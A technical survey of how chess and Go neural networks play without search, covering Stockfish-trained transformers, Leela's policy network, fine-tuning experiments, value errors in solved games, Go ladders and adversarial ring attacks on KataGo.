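The choice of training target also had a large effect. With the same number of games, action values beat state values by 235 Elo points and behavioral cloning by 492. But each position supplies about 30 action values and only one state value or best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three methods 40 million examples, state and action values performed about equally well, and both still beat behavioral cloning by about 250 points.

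Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioral cloning falls behind because its labels contain less information. Each label gives the best move but not how good it is or how close the alternatives come. The results fit this explanation. In the comparison by number of games, the cloned network chose Stockfish's move almost as often as the state-value player (in 56.7% of positions against 58.5%) but solved far fewer puzzles, so its errors were evidently worse. Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hex when they compared chosen moves with visit shares as training targets.

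Ruoss and colleagues expect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the 250-point gap. It may not, because the value players also use about 30 evaluations per move. AlphaZero and Leela train their policies on full visit distributions, yet in the tournament their value lookups still beat their policies by 215 and 126 points respectively. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual advantage of value lookup on puzzles at about 150 points. So some of the gap probably comes from comparing every move one step ahead.

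Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move to produce the training labels made no clear difference to the small network's puzzle score, which went from 84.0% to 83.3%. At that size, the limit seems to be the network's ability to learn from the labels, not the labels' accuracy.

### Why humans and programs give different ratings

The largest network has a Lichess blitz rating of 2,299 from 228 games, nearly all against programs, and one of 2,895 from 174 games against humans only. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

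Lichess ratings against humans and against programs are clearly not on the same scale. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position rated 2,940 against programs, only 45 points above the network's rating against humans, but in the tournament the same Stockfish was 636 points stronger than the network. A user in the forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* reports that the program Zahak was rated about 2,400 on Lichess and 3,270 on a list for chess programs. Ratings among programs on Lichess seem to be low and close together, so a rating of 2,299 there may correspond to a considerably higher one against humans.

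The network's style probably adds to the difference. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master level or above to study its games, and the players found that it plays aggressively and often sacrifices material for an attack. These sacrifices are hard for humans to answer even when they are unsound, but programs refute the unsound ones. In most of its losses to programs, the network made a single tactical mistake that decided the game, such as taking a pawn with a bishop that a pawn advance then trapped.

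In one game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated the position as better for itself, while Stockfish evaluated it as better for the opponent. One move later, the network's evaluation also favored the opponent. Searching one move further would have revealed this change before the sacrifice.

Winning positions cause a different problem. When several moves fall in the top bin, the network cannot distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can keep switching from one winning line to another and never finish the game. This matters more against programs, which play on in positions where human opponents often resign.

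This is the reason for the Stockfish check in won positions. The check means the Lichess ratings are not purely the network's, although it does not help the network reach a winning position. The network still scored about 95% against the 2,000-rated Stockfish in Badanin's matches, which allowed no search, so it does not depend heavily on this help.

The input also omits the game's history, so the network cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would allow a draw. The program partly corrects this by setting the value of any move that would complete the repetition to 50%, but it still cannot detect a forced repetition several moves ahead.

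Ruoss and colleagues drew criticism for calling a rating of 2,895 grandmaster level. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people have to seek out programs on Lichess to play them, so the challengers may be unusual. Lichess ratings also run higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation, which requires 2,500 for the grandmaster title. DeepMind team members replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against humans. The post's author then accepted the claim.

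Two losses in 365 games show that the network was much stronger than most of its opponents, but results this one-sided don't determine its rating precisely. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler thought the human opponents in the published games were not very strong. In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, Sadler (2024) guessed that the network's rating corresponds to about 2,500 over the board. That would put the network at the edge of grandmaster strength in blitz. In slower games, the extra time would help humans but not the network.

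### Tests on unfamiliar positions

A network that has only learned patterns from ordinary games should fail when those patterns are missing. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game starts. Its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this more systematically in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed from Ruoss's data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on squares of the same color. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the remaining data by behavioral cloning. They then tested it, without restricting it to legal moves, on positions of the kinds they had removed and on others further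 from normal chess.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
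| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks, no pawns | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network mostly followed the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions. Even with up to 15 white knights on the board, nine out of ten of its moves were legal. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, each time by moving a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to protect the king. The network must have learned how the pieces move in a form that works on new boards, because it could not have done this by merely storing positions.

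The action-value networks learned less than this about legality. When Ruoss and colleagues let their network choose from all possible moves, it picked a legal one in 0.5% of test positions, because its training never included illegal moves. The program normally supplies the list of legal moves, so this doesn't weaken its play.

The network's ability to choose good moves carried over less well, though the size of the loss depends on the test. In puzzles, where only one move is good, the drop from 70.5% to 67.7% is within sampling error. The drop is much larger in game positions with extra pieces, perhaps partly because the network gets credit only for choosing Stockfish's move, and a player with three queens usually has many ways to win.

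The starting positions show more clearly what the network had memorized. In the 959 Chess960 positions, it advanced the queen's pawn or the c-pawn two squares 72% of the time, whatever pieces stood behind them. Stockfish chose those two moves 28% of the time and varied its choice with the arrangement. The 88.8% in the last column is not very informative here, because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves and only about a dozen that the network or Stockfish would plausibly play.

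On the boards full of knights and rooks, the network appears to have chosen little better than at random. White has roughly 70 legal moves in such a position, so a random move would be among Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that pawn structures carry most of the familiar patterns in chess, so a player facing scattered pieces has to calculate from the rules, which is hard for a player that relies on patterns. The network knew the rules on these boards but could not use them to find good moves.

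Full games gave a similar result. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960, a fall of about 240 Elo points relative to the same opponents. Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so unfamiliar openings alone cannot account for the loss. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. There the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, and finished last. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colors.)

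On Lichess, the same network was rated 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960, so shuffling the pieces seemed to make no difference. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also rely on memorized openings and so lose as much strength in Chess960 as the network does. But the network also faced different opponents in the two variants. Humans were its opponents in 14% of standard games and 57% of Chess960 games, and its Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings. The tournament is better evidence because the network played the same opponents in both variants.

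The network in these tests was rated about 1,550, far below Ruoss's networks, partly because it trained on about a sixteenth as many examples and used one evaluation per move. A stronger network might calculate better on strange boards. Nobody has reported the same tests for the 270-million-parameter action-value network. They would show whether its greater strength comes from better calculation or from a larger stock of patterns.

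## Leela Chess Zero's policy network playing alone

Leela Chess Zero's networks, unlike those of Ruoss and colleagues, learn from a Monte Carlo tree search guided by a similar network. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Gary Linscott, a Stockfish co-author, began Leela as a chess version of the Go program Leela Zero. Leela normally plays with search, but its latest policy network is one of the strongest known players that evaluate each position only once.

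### Training on stored games

Leela's developers train "T" networks by self-play and "J" networks on stored games from older T networks, according to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play. The J networks were stronger, and Leela used them in tournaments.

Monroe and colleagues trained the main playing network in *Chessformer* in the same way. They used games from an April 2024 self-play run, taken from after the run's strength had leveled off. A transformer with about 100 million parameters played these games, searching 600 nodes before each move. The new network trains on the same targets as AlphaZero, but it plays no games during training and does not influence the search that produced its data. Reusing old games saves most of the compute that AlphaZero's method needs.

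The stored games can supply more data than a network needs. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained an earlier network on 500 million games of about 200 positions each. Training sampled about 15 billion positions, at most a sixth of those available, and the network did not overfit.

The *Chessformer* network has 191 million parameters and became stronger than the network that played its training games. It could do so because its training targets came from the older network combined with a 600-node search. That combination was probably still much stronger than the new network playing without search, since 400 simulations added 566 rating points to a Leela network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament.

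In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained students on games by convolutional networks and on games by transformers, and the students came out almost equally strong. They conclude that the strength of the teacher's search matters far more than the type of network behind it. The result suggests that a student can learn equally well from a teacher with a different architecture. It is weaker evidence that the teacher's strength matters, because they don't report comparing strong and weak teachers. When Ruoss and colleagues made that comparison by giving Stockfish ten times as long, it made no clear difference to a small student. Perhaps a teacher has to be much stronger than its student, but strength beyond that adds little.

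### Strength with one evaluation per move

Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament with 200 games between each pair of players. They set the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network to 2,299, its value in the earlier tournament. Operations are the arithmetic steps needed to choose one move.

| Player | Method | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, 191 million parameters | Policy alone | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
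| Leela transformer, 191 million | Value lookup | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million | Policy alone | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million | Value lookup | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Stockfish-trained transformer, 9 million | Value lookup | 2,044 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |
| Stockfish-trained transformer, 136 million | Value lookup | 2,257 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
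| Stockfish-trained transformer, 270 million | Value lookup | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

With a single evaluation, Leela's transformer was 75 points stronger than the largest Stockfish-trained network, which evaluates every legal move, and it needed about one fifty-sixth of the arithmetic. The gap in arithmetic may be larger, because the table's figure is based on 20 legal moves per position and the average is closer to 30.

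Value lookup still added 92 points to Leela's transformer, so the network's value output contains information about the next move that its policy output does not fully reflect.

These figures come from a different Leela network than the T82 network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. Their network was very probably a transformer, not a convolutional network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a T82 network that is a 15-layer transformer. It rated 2,268 in a tournament that fixed the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' Leela policy at 2,292. By contrast, a convolutional network rated only 2,096 in the *Chessformer* tournament.

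| Leela network | Type | Parameters | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82 | Transformer, 15 layers | About 109 million | Ruoss and colleagues (probably), Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues |
| BT4 | Transformer, 15 layers | 191 million | Monroe and colleagues, *Beyond Search-Imitation*, and a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues |
| Unnamed tournament network | Convolutional, depth 40 | 195 million | Monroe and colleagues |

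*Beyond Search-Imitation* identifies the network in *Chessformer* as a released BT4 checkpoint because the two match in every reported dimension and both solve 93.5% of the same 10,000 puzzles. *Chessformer* does not use the name BT4.

These ratings also depend on the program always playing the network's top move. When Sandmann and colleagues sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, the T82 network's rating fell from 2,268 to 1,367. A network trained on visit shares gives some probability to second-best moves and a little to bad ones, so a player that samples will choose several such moves over a whole game.

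### Why the architecture matters

A convolutional layer updates each square using the squares next to it. Information therefore needs seven layers to cross the board from a1 to h8, although a bishop covers that distance in one move. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by Leela's developers, reports that their convolutional networks had trouble with tactics involving distant squares. AlphaZero inherited the convolutional design from AlphaGo, and distant interactions matter less in Go.

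A transformer can connect any two squares within a single layer. For squares $i$ and $j$, the layer computes a score

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the layer computes from its current information about the two squares, and $b_{ij}$ is a bias for that pair. A softmax turns the scores for square $i$ into weights, and the square receives a weighted average of information from the whole board. The layer does this many times in parallel with different parameters.

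Monroe and colleagues compute the biases $b_{ij}$ from the whole position, whereas a simple transformer might use only the distance and direction between the squares. The whole position is relevant because a diagonal matters more when a bishop can use it, and distant squares affect each other less when locked pawns divide the board. In one of their examples, White has a rook on c1. The first term of the score favors important pieces and the bias favors squares a rook's move away. Together they make the rook's square attend to a pinned black knight on c5.

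To measure the effect, they trained small networks that differed mainly in how they encoded the location of squares. The simplest method gives each square a fixed label. Adding biases based on distance and direction raised strength by 40 Elo points over that method, and biases computed from the board position raised it by 83. A network with the second kind of bias needed only about 60% as much arithmetic to match the simplest one. Agreement with the search's moves rose only from 56.6% to 58.5%, so a small gain in imitation can bring a sizable gain in strength.

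The 278-point gap between the large transformer and the convolutional network is harder to interpret, because the two may also have trained on different data. But size does not explain why the convolutional network was weaker, since it had slightly more parameters and did more arithmetic per evaluation. One possible reason is that a transformer needs fewer layers to move information around the board, which leaves more for other calculations.

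The transformer network's advantage over the convolutional one is smaller when Leela searches than when the policy network plays alone. In 2,000-game matches with equal time for both sides, the transformer version won by 105 to 112 rating points, depending on the time limit. Search can correct many of the weaker network's mistakes. Draws also became common, which makes it harder for the stronger side to gain a large rating lead.

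### Longer mates

*Beyond Search-Imitation*, by Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, tests BT4 on positions with a forced checkmate. The network solves a position if its top move at every turn still forces mate within the original number of moves, so more than one move may count as correct. The test set has 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five.

| Mate in | Plies to calculate | Positions solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
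|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates require more correct moves, but that explains only part of the decline. A correct first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four, which the network solves 77.2% of the time. It solves 58.0% of mates in five, so it must find the first move about 75.2% of the time. The last column gives this estimate for each length. The estimates are approximate because the positions left after a correct first move may be easier or harder than those in the shorter set. If the network had found each move 98.9% of the time, it would have solved about 95% of the mates in five.

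Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested the same checkpoint and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. Both teams found much lower accuracy on long mates, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain because they scored the puzzles differently and used different sets of five-move mates.

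The decline does not show how many moves ahead the network calculates, because the network may recognize some long mates from familiar patterns and miss short ones that look unusual. Missing a mate also does not always lose the game, since a player who can force mate in five often has other ways to win.

### Is imitating a search the right objective?

These failures could mean the network is too small or has too few layers. Miłosz and colleagues argue that its training objective is also wrong for a player without search, for two reasons.

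The best move for a player that searches may not be the best move for one that doesn't. Suppose a sacrifice forces mate in five, but any later mistake loses the game. A strong search finds the mate and gives the sacrifice almost all its visits. After playing it, the raw network would face a mate in four, which it solves about 77% of the time. If a quiet alternative would score 85% for the raw network, the network should play that instead, but its training target favors the sacrifice.

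The second reason is that the training positions come from games between players that search, while a raw network's mistakes lead it to other positions. Guo and colleagues' Atari networks had the same problem.

An experiment by Sandmann and colleagues suggests that many tactical errors do not come from wrong training targets. They selected puzzles in which the T82 network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but chose another in its final output. They then ran the self-play search on these positions to see what target it would have produced. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

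In those positions, perfect imitation of the search would have solved the puzzle, so the network failed to imitate it. But puzzles are designed to have one clearly winning move, and a target based on search is least likely to be misleading in such positions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary positions, where the choice is often between a sharp line and a safe one. It also doesn't rule out the second reason, since these positions probably never occurred in training.

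### Fine-tuning for play without search

Miłosz and colleagues tested their argument by training BT4 further through self-play without search. The network plays 1,024 games at once and samples each move from its policy. For a move $a$ from position $s$ to position $s'$, training computes the advantage

$$A = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s),$$

where $v$ is the expected score, between 0 and 1, for the player to move. If the network expects to score 0.60 and the move leaves the opponent expecting 0.30, the advantage is $0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The value output also keeps training, so it learns to predict results between players that don't search.

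Repeating this can make the network favor one move so strongly that it stops trying others. The policy loss therefore includes a penalty:

$$-A\log\pi(a \mid s) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}, \pi).$$

The KL term grows when the new policy $\pi$ gives little probability to a move that the original policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gave a high probability. Some runs also used an adaptive temperature, which made sampling less random when the value output predicted the result with high confidence.

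Each run lasted 2,000 steps and used about two million positions. The last row of the table shows a control that trained for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions, with the test puzzles removed. In the tests, every player chose its top move.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2,400 or higher | Elo change | Score against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BT4) | 93.9% | 60.0% | – | – |
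| Self-play, no penalty | 94.0% | 60.8% | −0.5 | 53% |
| Self-play, KL penalty | 94.7% | 62.2% | +16.6 | 52% |
| Self-play, KL penalty, adaptive temperature | 94.9% | 62.7% | +11.7 | 52% |
| Self-play, reward for varied moves, adaptive temperature | 94.9% | 62.3% | −5.8 | 49% |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 | 22% |

Raising puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% removes about a sixth of the network's errors. Accuracy on mates in four also rose, from 77% to 81%. The gain in playing strength was much smaller, at most about 17 ± 8 points. That is the best of eight self-play results, each from a single run, so the true gain is probably lower. A version with the KL penalty reversed gained 16 points and did slightly better in direct games against the original, so the form of the penalty doesn't seem to matter much for strength.

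Fine-tuning mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice, and the fine-tuned network fixed 29% of those. It fixed none of the 390 positions where the original gave the correct move a probability below 5%. A policy trained by self-play learns only from moves it samples, and 2,000 steps gave the network little chance to discover moves it had almost ruled out.

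The small gain therefore does not show that imitation had brought the network close to its limit. Choosing moves by value lookup adds 92 points, which suggests that BT4's policy has room to improve. In one puzzle, the value output gave a queen sacrifice a 100% expected score and every alternative at most 62%, but the policy ranked the sacrifice third. The advantage formula uses the value after a move, so fine-tuning can teach the policy some of what value lookup would find. Two thousand steps of fine-tuning gained less than a fifth of the 92 points.

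The experiment also doesn't establish that imitation was the wrong objective. Self-play changed the target and the positions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't include a comparison with further imitation of search, which might have added 17 points as well. A stronger test would continue training on search targets in one run and, in another, train on targets from the same search applied to positions from the raw network's own games.

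The control trained on puzzles is clearer evidence that the choice of positions matters. It solved far more puzzles than any other version, including the hardest ones, but scored only 22% against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on positions unlike those in the network's own games. Every puzzle contains a winning continuation, so the network may have learned to play for tactics that ordinary positions don't offer.

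Other networks also show that solving more puzzles does not always go with a higher game rating. A six-million-parameter policy network trained by Monroe and Chalmers solved 65.3% of the puzzles and had a game rating of 2,105. The smallest Stockfish-trained network solved 85.5% but had a rating of 2,007 on the same scale.

### Master or grandmaster?

Lin and colleagues call BT4 grandmaster-level in their paper's title. In their own test against a human, it won 5–0 against a player rated above 2,100. A player rated 2,300 would be expected to score 76% against a 2,100-rated opponent and, ignoring draws, would win all five games about a quarter of the time. A 2,500-rated grandmaster would do so about 62% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence for the higher rating.

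BT4's rating of 2,374 doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on the rating that Ruoss and colleagues' network earned against other programs, and that rating doesn't convert reliably to a FIDE rating. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues guess that the Leela policy network they studied plays at about 2,400 FIDE, but say this is tricky to estimate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the T82 network as a Lichess bot, which earned ratings of 2,306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in rapid. The bot sampled its first five moves for variety, which probably made it somewhat weaker.

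The best argument for calling BT4 grandmaster-level is indirect. Ruoss and colleagues' network beat a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz, and BT4 is somewhat stronger against programs, so it plausibly plays blitz at grandmaster strength. Miłosz and colleagues still prefer "master" because nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours for a game.

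## Go and solved games: positions that raw networks misjudge

A rating averages over many positions, so it does not show which ones a network gets wrong. Such positions are easiest to find in small, completely solved games and in certain Go positions that people can read out with certainty. Networks trained by AlphaZero's method make large errors in both. In Go, some persist even when the network guides a search of ten million simulations.

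### Small games with known answers

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. With perfect play, both versions of tic-tac-toe end in a draw and the first player wins Connect Four. AlphaZero used 25 simulations per move in both versions of tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four. It soon played ordinary tic-tac-toe optimally with search.

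Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, replayed the tic-tac-toe test games without search, and the results were considerably worse. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand legal positions, so the number of positions to learn does not explain the drop. Part of it may come from sampling moves instead of always playing the top one, a change that lowered the chess rating of Leela's T82 network by about 900 points.

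The value output also made mistakes. Grupen and colleagues compared its prediction $v$ with the true result $z^*$ in every legal tic-tac-toe position, using the squared error $(z^*-v)^2$, which has a maximum of 4. An error above 1 means the network predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. In about 4% of positions the error was above 3, so the network was confidently wrong. Errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

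The two outputs can also contradict each other. In one position, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function allows this because it trains each output on its own target and never compares them. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the values after each legal move into a second policy,

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}},$$

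where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$ and $v$ is the value for the player who made the move. They then compute the KL divergence between the program's usual policy and $\pi_v$.

This measure of disagreement can be high even when both outputs are perfect. Values lie between −1 and 1, so $\pi_v$ can make the best move at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the worst. Suppose one of seven moves in Connect Four wins and the other six lose. With perfect values, $\pi_v$ gives the winning move a probability of only 0.55. A perfect policy gives it 1, so the divergence is 0.59. This may help explain why, when they started training games from random positions, the measured disagreement stayed high even though the value output made almost no large errors. The value errors are therefore better evidence of a problem than the divergence is.

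Their remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training. In self-play, the program sometimes picks its move from $\pi_v$ instead of the visit shares. It also adds a rotated, reflected or color-swapped copy of each position to the training data, choosing the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's. With these changes, the share of tic-tac-toe positions with errors above 3 fell to 0.6%, and the divergence halved. The policy also played much better without search, though still not perfectly.

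The larger games have too many positions to check every one, so Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself using its least favored moves, and collected endgame positions where the value error was above 1.

| Game | Positions found | Average error, AlphaZero | Average error, VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

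The comparison favors VISA-VIS, because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero had failed. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, however, three separately trained AlphaZero networks misjudged the same positions, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

In these games, the main cause seems to be a lack of suitable training examples. VISA-VIS did not add layers, and starting from random positions nearly eliminated large value errors in tic-tac-toe. Picking moves from $\pi_v$ may help for the same reason. It gives even bad moves a reasonable chance of being played, so self-play reaches positions that search would normally avoid.

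### Ladders

A Go player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty. Each time the defender extends the group to two liberties, the attacker immediately fills one of them.

Suppose White has a stone at column 4, row 4, written (4,4), and Black has stones at (3,4), (4,3) and (5,3). Black plays (4,5), which leaves White one liberty, at (5,4). White extends there and now has liberties at (6,4) and (5,5). Black plays (6,4) and White extends to (5,5). Black plays (5,6), White extends to (6,5), and this pattern, called a ladder, continues diagonally across the board. If the rest of the board is empty, the ladder ends in the far corner after 59 moves, and Black captures 30 stones.

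If White already has a stone at (16,16), the fleeing group connects to it, gains liberties and escapes. Black is then left with a long line of weak stones. Whether Black should start the ladder therefore depends on a single stone twelve lines away.

Ordinary code can solve ladders easily because each player has only one sensible move at almost every step. A raw network instead has to pass information about the distant stone through its layers. Each of AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers moves that information only one point, so this ladder needs at least twelve layers.

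AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 layers, which was enough to connect the two stones. It also wouldn't need a layer for each of the 59 moves, because the pattern repeats every four moves, shifted one point along the diagonal. But each layer has its own parameters, so the network would have to learn this shift separately in many layers. Other stones near the path make the calculation harder.

Silver and colleagues were surprised at how late AlphaGo Zero learned ladders. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied this more closely in *ELF OpenGo*, using Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. Their program was superhuman, and an early version had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The researchers collected 100 ladder positions and counted the program's mistakes in them throughout training.

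The program never fully mastered ladders. It got better at them while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed the same, but got worse after each cut in the rate and then recovered. The number of layers never changed, so these swings suggest that the network had trouble learning ladders reliably, not just that it had too few layers to read them. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize particular situations instead.

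The program made these mistakes while using search. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced but did not eliminate them. In principle, 1,600 simulations are more than enough to follow a single 59-move line to its end. But the search goes deep only where the network's move probabilities and values direct it, so it may not search a misjudged ladder deeply enough.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that one of KataGo's inputs marks the stones that a player can capture in a ladder. Ordinary code reads the ladders before the network runs, so the raw network gets help from a small, specialized external search.

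Wu found that giving the network game-specific inputs significantly improved learning, although AlphaZero had succeeded without them. He did not measure how much of that gain came from the ladder input.

Ladders are still a standard example of the method's weaknesses. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo's mistakes as one reason to test Go programs on problems with proven solutions. Its solvers determine whether a group can survive, which extends such tests beyond ladders.

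### The circular-group attack

Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learns much like AlphaZero, but it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They compare its strength without search to that of a top-100 European player, though elsewhere they call it competitive with top professionals. Their first adversary beat the raw network in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

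The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before the capture. The adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is an enormous advantage. The attack has also beaten other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

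KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network released in May 2023. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary started winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tested two other defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch on its own self-play games. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded.

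| Network under attack | Adversary | Simulations per move by the network under attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Further trained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Further trained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
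| KataGo, December 2023 | Further trained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further trained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Further trained | 65,536 | 78% |

Search helped the 2022 network, but it still lost most of its games with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour. The results for one million and ten million simulations come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. By comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 simulations per move to be superhuman in ordinary play.

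Retraining worked well against attacks the network had already been trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary, using 256 simulations per move. Yet a new adversary could still beat the final version by varying the shape of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle.

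The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary did well against 512 simulations but almost never won against 4,096. The adversary from the final round won 42% of games against a much longer search, but its training took about a quarter as much computation as the defended network's. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

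The transformer experiment tested an explanation from KataGo's developer, who suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive. For example, a network might add up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the network could pass counts all the way around and include the same liberties twice. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so it might have avoided the problem.

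The transformer was also vulnerable. It reached roughly top human strength with 32,768 simulations per move, but even with twice as many, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations per move. Convolution may still make the problem worse, but it cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

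### Why networks make these errors and search keeps them

A network can misjudge a position because it has too few layers to compute the answer, or because it was trained on too few similar positions. Search does not always correct the error, because it relies on the same network's value estimates.

Ladders are the best evidence here that the networks lack enough serial computation. ELF OpenGo made fewer ladder mistakes with longer searches, and KataGo uses ordinary code to read ladders. The chess networks' lower accuracy on longer mates fits the same explanation. But long sequences are also harder to learn, and ELF OpenGo's uneven progress suggests that this contributes to the mistakes too. A clearer test would be to train networks with different numbers of layers on the same ladder positions.

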